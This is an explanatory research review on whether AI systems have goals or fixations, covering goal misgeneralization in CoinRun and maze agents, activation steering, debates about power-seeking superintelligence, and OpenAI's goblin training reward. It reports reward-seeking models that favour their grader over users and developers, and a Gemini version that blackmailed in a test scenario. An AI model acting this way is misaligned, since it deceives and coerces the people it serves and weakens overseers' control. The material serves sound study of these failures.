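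To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the model's activations. The better type of probe identified around 70% of the squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal close to their true positions but was poor at locating walls. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the map decoded by the probes. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. Those moves resemble sensible actions based on a mistaken belief.

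This evidence is suggestive at best. The real grid predicted about 87% of the moves, slightly more than the decoded map did. Two of the four moves are often equally good, so even an inaccurate map will approve some wrong moves by luck. Changing the activations at a single layer had no effect on the model's moves, which changed only when the researchers altered all the layers at once, at particular tokens. The probes therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it in the form they read.

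The evaluation addresses part of the objection by offering a way to separate a mistaken belief from a missing goal without relying entirely on an observer's interpretation of the moves. But the researchers knew which goal to test because they had written it into the prompt. If the goal were unknown, somebody would still have to propose candidates. Defining a goal by its predictions still helps, because observers who disagree about what to call a behaviour can agree on what happened when a route was blocked.

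### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to demonstrate goal misgeneralization experimentally. Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent starts each level at the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that lead to reward more likely. Only the coin gave reward, and during training it was always at the far right.

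The researchers then placed the coin elsewhere. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "get the coin" had earned the same reward, so only the new levels showed which described the agent's behaviour. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

Langosco and colleagues say that goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little reward in a new environment because it acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path the agent takes:

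p_agent(path) > p_device(path)

The left side is the probability that an agent pursuing a reward would produce the path, averaged over many possible rewards. The right side is the probability that a device would produce it, averaged over many possible devices. A device is a rule for choosing actions that does not aim at any reward. Suppose a level has ten places where a wrong move would end the run. A device that moves at random, with an even chance of making the correct move at each place, gets through about 0.1% of the time. An agent that aims for the right-hand end and makes the correct move 90% of the time gets through about 35% of the time.

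However, a device with exactly the right ten reactions built in would get through every time. The comparison therefore still depends on the researcher's judgement of how likely such a device was to begin with, although evidence from many new levels can outweigh that judgement.

Shah and colleagues also require that the system be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. In one of their examples, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that used the wrong order, the agent followed it just as skilfully and kept losing points. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which was a failure of capability because no goal explained the behaviour.

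The distinction affects how developers should respond. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would correct many failures of capability. But if the agent judges the results by the wrong standard, better predictions would make it more effective at reaching the wrong outcome.

Later work makes the CoinRun agent look less purposeful. *CoinRun* (2023) trained a similar agent, which got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline. In one level, it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. A goal of going right would explain this, but so would a habit of moving right that continues after the agent reaches the wall. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024)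 found signs that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, the coin plays no part in the agent's choices, so the agent does not prefer the wall to the coin. The evidence that it has a goal is that it gets through unfamiliar levels, each of which requires a different sequence of moves to reach the right-hand end.

One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes close to a fixation. They showed Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples in which the model asked the user for two unknown values and then calculated a result. When the expression was 6 + 2, with no unknowns, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered. Shah and colleagues describe the unintended goal as asking at least one question before answering. A habit of asking would produce the same behaviour as that goal, and nobody blocked the question to see whether the model would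 find another way to ask. Their definition is broad enough to include behaviour that the four tests might classify as a fixation.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

In one case, steering did redirect competent behaviour. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied a 3.5-million-parameter network that Langosco's team had trained to guide a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 block of squares at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

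In about 5,000 mazes where the cheese and the top right required different turns, three distances predicted the mouse's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing the cheese. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. Cheese just behind a wall therefore attracted the mouse more than its walking distance would suggest. Neither "get the cheese" nor "go to the top right" fully describes the network, and Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals that depend on the situation.

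About halfway through, the network has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to positions in the maze, so there are 32,768 activations in total. The researchers inspected the channels and found eleven whose activations were high where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place.

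They then set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a position they chose. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the real cheese. The route was different in each maze, and the way to a target often leads away from it at first, so changing this one number had redirected the network's ability to navigate.

The method worked much better for some places than for others, and best near the path from the mouse's starting point, at the bottom left, to the top right. One member of the team roughly estimated a 50% success rate for the top left corner and 14% for the bottom right, using about eleven altered activations. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average probability of each correct step towards the target was 0.647 when the researchers changed channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they changed all eleven channels.

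Small differences in that figure compound over a route. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the mouse would walk it without a mistake in 1.3% of attempts in the first case and 2.6% in the second. It can recover from a wrong step, so it would arrive more often than that. Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than either intervention, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

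A later analysis of the same network examined channel 121, which is closer to the output. In mazes like those from training, high activity in this channel almost always meant that the path to the cheese led up. In mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up 95% of the time when the channel was highly active, often away from the cheese. Changing the channel's values in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner raised the share in which the mouse found it from 40% to 52%. Part of the misgeneralization therefore came from a component that pushed the mouse up even when the path to the cheese led elsewhere.

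### A belief about the cheese or a desire for it

The team's first account of its work, the blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), called channel 55 part of the network's motivation to seek cheese. A commenter objected that the channel might only hold the network's belief about where the cheese is. In that case, changing channel 55 would be like moving a bakery's pin on someone's map, which changes where they walk but not what they want to buy.

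Other results in the post fit this reading. For a given maze, the researchers subtracted the network's activations without cheese from those with cheese and called the difference a cheese vector. Subtracting this vector while the network ran made the mouse ignore the cheese most of the time, but adding it had little effect. The vector worked in other mazes only if their cheese was in nearly the same place. If the vector carries the information "there is cheese here", adding it is redundant because the network already has that information. If adding it strengthened a desire for cheese, the mouse should have sought the cheese more often.

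Turner replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for a part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. On this view, any motivation consists of simpler operations that do not look like motives on their own, so a channel that seems only to record where the cheese is should not be surprising. The team also answered that several channels record the cheese's position but seem to trigger cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions. If so, each channel would start a particular kind of pursuit as well as record the position.

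The commenter accepted that motives must reduce to simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs could control a more capable agent. When plans are complicated, the same belief can lead to many actions, so no edit to a belief would reliably produce a behaviour such as "put the red balls in the blue basket". Turner agreed and said the main aim was to understand how training builds motivations.

The belief reading explains channel 55 better, mainly because adding the cheese vector did so little. The maze network is still just as good evidence about goals, because a false belief about where the cheese is can redirect the mouse only if the network already uses such beliefs to choose where to go. In terms of the four tests, the researchers changed a belief and the actions changed to match. Training had taught the network to pursue cheese, and steering changed where it went to find it. Claude's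 training had not taught it to pursue the Golden Gate Bridge in a comparable way, so the clamp had no such pursuit to redirect.

### The bridge model under the four tests

The bridge model constantly mentioned the bridge, even where it did not belong, but it does not seem to have guided conversations strategically so that it could mention it more. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* makes this observation without systematic evidence, but the published conversations are consistent with it.

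The closest example of a blocked route is riceissa's game, in which the model agreed not to mention the bridge and then wrote "the iconic San Francisco bridge". A clamp that raises the probability of many words connected with the bridge would produce the same phrase, so the phrase need not be a new means to the same end. It also broke the rule as plainly as the name would have. A model with the goal of talking about the bridge could have done better by persuading the user to drop the game.

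The replies also show no sign that the model held back so it could say more about the bridge later. It put the bridge into spending advice, a love story and a recipe, apparently without regard for whether the user would want to hear more. Nobody changed its beliefs about how to keep the subject going, so there is no evidence either way on that test.

The steered model kept some of its competence and used it to answer requests such as one for a pretzel recipe, but its fixation on the bridge interfered with those answers. In CoinRun, by contrast, the agent's jumping and dodging helped it reach the right-hand end of the level, which was the unintended outcome.

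These observations favour a fixation, but a goal would have been hard to detect in the demo. The model could only write replies to one user, and saying "bridge" was always the quickest way to mention the bridge, so a fixation and a goal of maximizing mentions would often have produced the same text.

### A test with tools and a reason for silence

Suppose the steered model is an assistant answering a question about cooking. A program checks its reply for any mention of the bridge. If there is none, the model gains access to a tool; otherwise, the session ends. The instructions explain these rules in advance. The tool publishes a long article about the bridge in half the trials and deletes articles about the bridge in the other half.

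Both versions of the instructions name the bridge equally often and ask for silence in the same words, so a general tendency to follow instructions or any difficulty in avoiding the subject would affect both equally. A model with the goal of producing more text about the bridge would stay silent more often when silence leads to publishing. For example, silence in 80% of the publishing trials and 50% of the deleting trials would be evidence of a goal, while equal rates would favour a fixation.

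If the clamp is so strong that the model can never avoid the bridge, the model will fail in both conditions, and the result won't show what it would do if it could. The researchers would need a steering strength at which it stays silent about half the time in the deleting trials. They would also need to check that the test is within the model's abilities, which they could do by telling an unsteered model to maximize text about the bridge and running it through the same trials. If that model failed too, the steered model's failure would mean little.

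If the model behaved differently in the two conditions, further variations would be worth testing. The researchers could reverse the rule, so that mentioning the bridge gives access to the publishing tool, and see whether the model starts to mention the bridge. They could disable that tool and leave an email tool that would serve the same purpose. They could also check whether the articles were any good, or whether the text became incoherent once the model was free to write about the bridge.

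Even a clear pass would not show where the goal came from. Fiction contains many obsessive characters who wait for the right moment to act, and a steered model might continue the text as such a character would. Its behaviour would meet the definition of a goal while the role lasted, but it would be evidence about the role and might disappear in a different conversation.

If steering works by changing prior odds, the rates should be equal in the two conditions, because both concern the bridge. None of the steering experiments described so far compared the two conditions or offered the model more of its subject later if it stayed silent about it now.

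### Would advanced AI be single-minded?

A model that returns to one subject whatever it is asked can look like a small version of an AI that pursues one goal above all else. Researchers disagree about whether advanced AI would be that single-minded. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes a common form of the idea, which assumes that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He argues that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations, or personas, from the text they learn to predict, and that later training mostly selects among these rather than creating a new goal. He still takes the danger seriously. He expects some harmful behaviours to be coherent and persistent, and accepts that models become more coherent over long tasks as they become more capable.

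Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how coherent models' failures are. They separated errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Suppose the correct answer is 0. A model that always answers 1 has a squared error of 1, all of it from bias. A model that answers 1 half the time and −1 the other half also has an average squared error of 1, but all of it comes from variance, because its average answer is correct. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

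The researchers sampled at least 30 attempts at most questions from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. The tasks covered science, general knowledge, programming and AI safety. Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned for longer. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent but about equally accurate.

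Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent ones on the hardest, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than how to pursue it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

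However, this measure is of limited use for understanding goals. According to the critique *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a rock is perfectly coherent by this definition because it always does the same thing. A model that hardly ever fails could also count as highly "incoherent" if it had almost no bias and slightly more variance. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's researchers, replied that this would still be a better position, because any unintended goals would not be consistent across copies of the model or over time. The reply is reasonable for errors that vary at random, but a high share of variance does not show that the remaining bias is harmless.

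If someone asked the bridge model the same unrelated question 30 times and it brought up the bridge each time, its error would be mostly bias. It would count as coherent under the measure, although it shows no sign of finding different ways to bring up the bridge as circumstances change. Consistent errors can be expected from a fixation as well as from a goal, so the four tests are needed to tell them apart.

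*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the paper's experiments leave its conclusion open. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that "incoherence" combines failures with different causes and remedies. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that they only tested tasks with known correct answers and, they believe, no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what its designers wanted. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, bias would come to dominate as models improve.

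People who expect advanced AI to pursue coherent goals also dispute how their view is described. A comment on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a critical response to Amodei, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the number of things an AI wants makes no difference to how dangerous it is. He says an AI that wants paperclips and staples would be as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips, and that the single-goal example is just easier to explain. *On the Adolescence of Technology* argues that power is useful for almost any set of goals. It predicts that the psychological complexity of current models will fall away as they become capable enough to act optimally.

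*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for that expectation. ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Byrnes argues that an AI could achieve impressive things either by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about the future it wants. He says today's language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, so they are not ruthless by default. But people have built science and industry far beyond anything their ancestors could have shown them. To do the same, an AI would have to select ideas and plans by their results, and a system that does this will use any available means unless its designers find a way to prevent it.

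A commenter replied that developers already train language models increasingly by reinforcement learning, and that such models might learn to pursue outcomes while keeping the humanlike motives they began with, much as people usually pursue outcomes without being ruthless. Byrnes thinks that over a long enough period of independent discovery, selection by results would outweigh what the model had learned from imitation. Experiments can't yet settle the disagreement, because it concerns systems that learn independently for far longer than those in the studies above.

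Amodei and Byrnes agree that current language models don't relentlessly pursue one outcome, but they disagree about what further training will do. The bridge model supports neither forecast, because its clamp made one subject dominate its replies without adding a search for actions that would bring about more of it. In Byrnes's argument, that search is what makes single-mindedness dangerous.

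## How training history fixes a goal

Two goals fitted the CoinRun agent's training equally well, and in such cases it would help to know in advance which one a network will learn. Brown and Young (2026) did the fullest experimental work on this question in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained hundreds of small agents to reach objects in mazes, then gave them choices that their training had not determined.

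### Coloured shapes in a maze

Each maze was an 8 by 8 grid, with walls on roughly a fifth of the squares. The agent saw a picture of the maze and moved one square at a time towards a goal object, such as a red cross. It earned 1 point for reaching the object, which ended the attempt, and lost 0.1 points for every other move, so shorter routes scored higher. Every attempt used a new maze, so the agent could not succeed by memorizing a route.

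The goal was a black, red or blue object shaped like a cross, plus, diamond or ring, which makes 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each. They then copied these agents and trained each copy on one of the eight red or black goals, which produced 96 agents with two stages of training. Each stage lasted 3 million moves. A further 190 agents, whose training could include a second object that gave no reward, brought the total to 298.

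To test an agent, the researchers put two objects in a maze and recorded which one it reached first, if it reached either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, some of which included a colour or shape that had never been a goal. The 108 agents trained without extra objects had never seen two objects in the same maze, so their training had never rewarded choosing one object over another.

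Their choices could easily have been erratic. As a check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo formula behind chess ratings:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score of A − score of B)/400))

If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should reach A first about 76% of the time, ignoring attempts in which it reaches neither. If B also scores 200 points more than C, the agent should reach A before C about 91% of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

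The agents therefore had something close to a stable ranking of objects, although nothing in their training had required one. They could also reach an object by different routes in different mazes, as a system with a goal should. The experiments are good evidence that the agents pursued objects competently and consistently, but they cover only part of the four tests. They did not test whether an agent would pass up one object to get more later, or how it would act on a false belief about where an object was.

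### What the agents came to value

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature by averaging the scores of all the objects that had it. "Value" here is a summary of the agent's choices and implies nothing about feelings.

Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. The reward did not distinguish the goal's colour from its shape, so the difference must come from how easily the network learned each feature. Earlier research had found a similar bias towards shape in convolutional networks, the type of image-processing network these agents used.

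Agents also kept values from the first stage of training after the second. One agent learned to reach a blue diamond and then a red cross. After the second stage it valued crosses, but it still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, which an agent trained only on the red cross did not share. Across the two-stage agents, those whose first goal had included a feature preferred it more strongly than those whose first goal had lacked it. Agents trained on a greater variety of features also pursued more kinds of object.

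A feature shared by both goals gained value and kept a preference for the new feature from forming. When an agent learned to reach a red diamond and then a red cross, its preference for red grew stronger. It valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did, even though it had spent the whole second stage of training reaching them.

The order of the stages can therefore matter. An agent that learns the red cross first and the red diamond second tends to value crosses much more than one that learns them in the opposite order. When the two goals shared no feature, as with a blue diamond and a red cross, reversing the order made little difference.

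### Gradient starvation

The weak preference for crosses resembles an effect in image classifiers that *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named gradient starvation. The gradient gives the changes to the weights that would reduce the network's error fastest, and training repeatedly makes small changes in that direction. With the usual measure of error, the correction from each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer.

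Suppose a network is learning to tell dogs from cats, and the brightness of the picture is enough to raise p, the probability it gives the correct label, from 50% to 99%. The correction from that picture then shrinks from 0.5 to 0.01. Ears and whiskers would also help identify the animal, but as long as brightness works, the training signal for learning them is a fiftieth of what it was.

The 2018 paper tested a version of this example by training a standard network on brightened dog pictures and darkened cat pictures, then testing it on unaltered ones. The paper concluded that the brightness difference had starved all the other features. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes a simpler case, where a network had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the horizontal position alone could almost separate them, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After a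 slight shift made the horizontal position sufficient, the network ignored the vertical one.

Similarly, in the mazes, an agent trained on red diamonds already goes to red objects, so it can reach a red cross before it has learned anything about crosses. Since it already earns the reward, further training teaches it little about them. The training curves fit this explanation. Performance often dropped when the goal changed and then recovered quickly, but some agents showed no drop because the new goal had a feature they already pursued.

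Brown and Young also mention loss of plasticity, in which networks become worse at learning as training goes on. This is a less convincing explanation for the weak preference for crosses. The two groups of agents had trained for equally long, so a general decline in the ability to learn should have affected both, but the preference for the new feature was weaker when the two goals shared the other feature. However, the researchers measured choices and not gradients, so the case for starvation in the mazes is indirect.

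### Latent policy gradients

If these effects follow a pattern, we should be able to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training. Brown and Young developed a method for this called latent policy gradients. It replaces the 4.8 million weights of the real network with ten numbers and simulates how reward would change them. The simulation resembles an older model of animal conditioning that explains a similar effect called blocking, in which an animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone played with the light.

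In the simulation, each object has a value v, which is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. The probability that the agent reaches a goal when no other object is present is

P = e^v / (1 + e^v)

A goal with a value of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a higher value makes success more likely. At each stage of training, the simulation adjusts the ten numbers in small steps to increase this objective:

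J = P + τ·h(P), where h(P) = −P·ln P − (1 − P)·ln(1 − P)

The first term is the probability of success. The second contains the entropy h, which is highest when P is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain. It keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and the constant τ sets how much it counts. Setting the slope of J to zero shows that learning stops when

v = 1/τ

The best fit to the real agents gave τ = 0.698. Training therefore raises the goal's value to about 1.43, for a success rate of about 81%. When the maze contains a second, unrewarded object, the simulation also includes the probability of going to that object, and training can lower the value of its features.

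This stopping point explains most of the findings. As a simplified example, suppose that every feature is equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and training stops when the goal's value reaches 1.4. The colour and the shape of the goal share the increase equally:

gain for each feature = (1.4 − current value of the goal) / 2

The table shows the values at the end of training.

| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
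|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.35 |

In the third row, red already has a value of 0.70 when the second stage begins, so the red cross starts halfway to the stopping point, and red and cross gain only 0.35 each. Red ends up stronger than it would after one stage, and cross ends up with half the value it would otherwise have had. Diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage changes it. Reversing the order of the stages swaps the values of cross and diamond.

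The real method allows some features to be easier to learn than others. It uses a matrix, a table of numbers that sets how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects another. The fitted learning rates were 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. With these rates and starting values of zero, cross gets about two thirds of the value when the goal is a red cross, while diamond gets less than half when the goal is a red diamond. This matches the choices of the agents trained on those objects. Some features also affected each other. For example, training on a diamond raised the fitted value of circles, which had never been a goal.

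### How well the predictions fit

The method has 57 adjustable constants, which all 298 agents share. Brown and Young compared its predictions with the agents' choices using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match. In one test, they fitted the constants to agents from three quarters of the training histories and predicted the choices of the rest. In a harder test, they fitted the constants only to agents with one stage of training and predicted the choices of agents with two.

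| Method of prediction | Error on held-out histories | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 |
| Same method, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 |
| Same method, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 |

These are strong results for so few constants. Fitting the value of every feature directly to each agent's own choices took 2,980 numbers and gave an error of 0.125. The method's error on the same data was 0.151, so it achieved about 89% of the possible improvement over equal probabilities. It also identified the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs with a clear preference, although this fell to 79.03% after excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object.

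The table also shows that ignoring the first stage of training makes the predictions much worse, so the last goal an agent trained on is a poor guide to what it will pursue. Ignoring the order of the stages makes the predictions only slightly worse. Order matters greatly for some agents, such as those trained on a red diamond and a red cross, but accounts for little of the variation across all agents. Brown and Young add that their method may not yet fully describe the effects of order.

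### Why traits spread during training

Colours and shapes are convenient because the experimenter chooses them. When a language model is trained, nobody has a complete list of the features that might gain value. Researchers have therefore begun to study which traits reinforcement learning makes more common. A trait can be any measurable property of a model's outputs or activations.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe how the average of a trait changes under natural selection. In the simplest case, where training makes each attempt more common in proportion to its reward, the equation is

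change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's attempts begin by restating the question, and 60% of these succeed compared with 40% of the others. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so one round of training raises the share of attempts that restate the question from 50% to 60%. The share rises even if restating the question contributes nothing and only tends to accompany careful work. In the paper's simulation of a simple learner, traits that correlated positively with reward became more common and those that correlated negatively became rarer, although the reward was the same in every version.

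Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It aims to measure the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, so that developers can act on the cause of an unwanted trait. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model chooses the actions it believes its grader will reward.

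Suppose a model receives 1,000 rounds of training. If they all take place in one environment, every round can reinforce a trick that works only there. If they are spread evenly over 100 environments, only ten rounds can reinforce that trick, but all 1,000 can still reinforce a strategy that works everywhere. This assumes that reinforcing the strategy in one environment makes the model more likely to use it in the others.

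*Physics of RL*, a blog post with a simple mathematical model, reaches a similar conclusion. In the model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even when it is very rare at first, provided that the training is varied enough. The required variety plotted against the starting probability is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in the starting probability multiplies the required variety by about the same factor. Geodesic's *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which training favours what the model already tends to do. A strategy that the model uses often has more chances to earn reward and so become more common.

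Evidence from actual language models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught them that their grader and their users or developers wanted different things. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect in the open model Olmo 3 and did not find it. Reinforcement learning therefore does not always increase reward-seeking, and these two results cannot show whether the variety of the training explains why they differed.

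### From maze agents to language models

Brown and Young's small maze agents began with random weights and trained for at most two stages, with one goal object at a time. By contrast, a language model has already learned a vast number of concepts from text before its first reward, and a prompt can give it a new task without any training. The researchers used one type of network, one training algorithm and one random starting point for each agent. Their method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of its parts' values, which would fail for a goal such as "tell the truth unless the user has asked for fiction".

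*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports similar findings from another kind of training, in which student models pick up a preference from a teacher model's outputs even when those outputs are unrelated to the preference. Among four shades of red, the students' preferences for related shades grew together at first. Later, red and scarlet overtook the teacher's preferred shade, vermilion, and stayed ahead until the end. So related traits can compete during training, and the teacher's trait may not end up the strongest.

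Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report a case in which the effects of a language model's training history were hard to remove. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had learned only by imitating example replies and had unusual traits, including confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in an artificial test scenario. These two traits came largely from the model that had written the examples. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the replies removed the traits, but deleting the prompts and their replies did not. A developer who searched the training data only for examples of blackmail could therefore miss the cause. The mechanism may be quite different from the one in the mazes, but in both cases the final behaviour depends on parts of the training that are not obviously related to it.

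### What a clamp leaves out

In the mazes, features compete for credit. Red and cross both led to the same reward, and the value red already had reduced what cross could gain. A clamp involves no such competition because the weights do not change while it is on. It does weaken the other contents of the residual stream, but this affects what the model can express at the time, not what it learns to pursue.

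Unlike training, a clamp also has no lasting effect once it is switched off. The agent that had learned to reach blue diamonds still valued them after 3 million moves of training on red crosses. If Anthropic's researchers had switched off the bridge clamp and turned up a feature for the Eiffel Tower, the bridge clamp would not have affected a new conversation. Nor would the Eiffel Tower clamp have done so if they had used it first and then replaced it with the bridge clamp.

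Most importantly for the question about goals, the clamp did not depend on success. It held the bridge feature at the same level whether a reply helped the user or ruined a recipe. The maze agents developed a preference for crosses because reaching them had earned reward, and the same reward had taught them to find their way around walls. The skill and the preference developed together, which helps explain why the agents use the skill to reach crosses in a new maze. No reward had linked Claude's skills to the bridge in this way.

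## Fixations learned from reward

OpenAI accidentally rewarded its models for mentioning goblins. Over several versions of ChatGPT, goblins, gremlins and other creatures appeared more and more often in the models' metaphors, eventually even in a coding tool. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a single training reward. It is an unusually well-documented case of training giving a widely used model an unintended fixation.

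### How the goblins spread

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked them to include "goblin" in the check. Use of the word in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" had risen by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

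The increase was larger with GPT-5.4. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* reports complaints that the word appeared in "almost every conversation", although the people who complain are likely to be those who saw it most. A second analysis found that the mentions were concentrated in the Nerdy personality, an optional style whose hidden instructions told the model to be a playful and enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". An average Nerdy reply therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as an average reply in other styles:

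(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

The instructions asked for playful language, which could explain some of this difference. To check whether training had added to it, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers to the same training tasks with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets, answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher on the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. Mentioning a goblin was apparently an easy way to seem playful, so the reward favored creature words even though nobody had intended it to.

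OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without them. The absolute increases could still have been very different. For example, mentions might have risen from 2% to 6% of replies with the instructions and from 0.03% to 0.09% without them. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the log-odds of mentioning a goblin equally in both settings, because adding a constant to the log-odds of a rare event multiplies its probability by a nearly constant factor. In that respect, the reward may have acted like a weak steering vector that was always on. OpenAI did not test this explanation, and other forms of transfer could produce the same pattern.

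In mid-March 2026 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. OpenAI also removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and its creature mentions rose again compared with GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids mentioning goblins, raccoons, pigeons and all other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

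### The evidence for the feedback loop

OpenAI explains the spread as a loop of five steps. The later steps involve fine-tuning on example replies.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Training rewards a playful style | Direct: OpenAI designed a reward for this purpose |
| 2. Some rewarded answers contain a creature word | Direct: the comparison of answers found that the reward tended to favour them |
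| 3. The word becomes more common in the model's answers during training | Direct: OpenAI tracked the increase with and without the Nerdy instructions |
| 4. Developers reuse the model's answers as examples for fine-tuning | Partial: GPT-5.5's examples contained many creature words, but OpenAI did not report how many came from rewarded answers |
| 5. Imitating the examples makes the word more common still | Inferred: OpenAI reported no comparison of training with and without these examples |

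A change to a model's weights can affect its replies under any instructions, so the last two steps are not needed to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy instructions. They are more useful for explaining how the habit passed from one model to the next. But the reward could also explain this, because GPT-5.5 may have been trained with it before OpenAI found the problem. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the creature examples and one without, would show how much the examples contributed.

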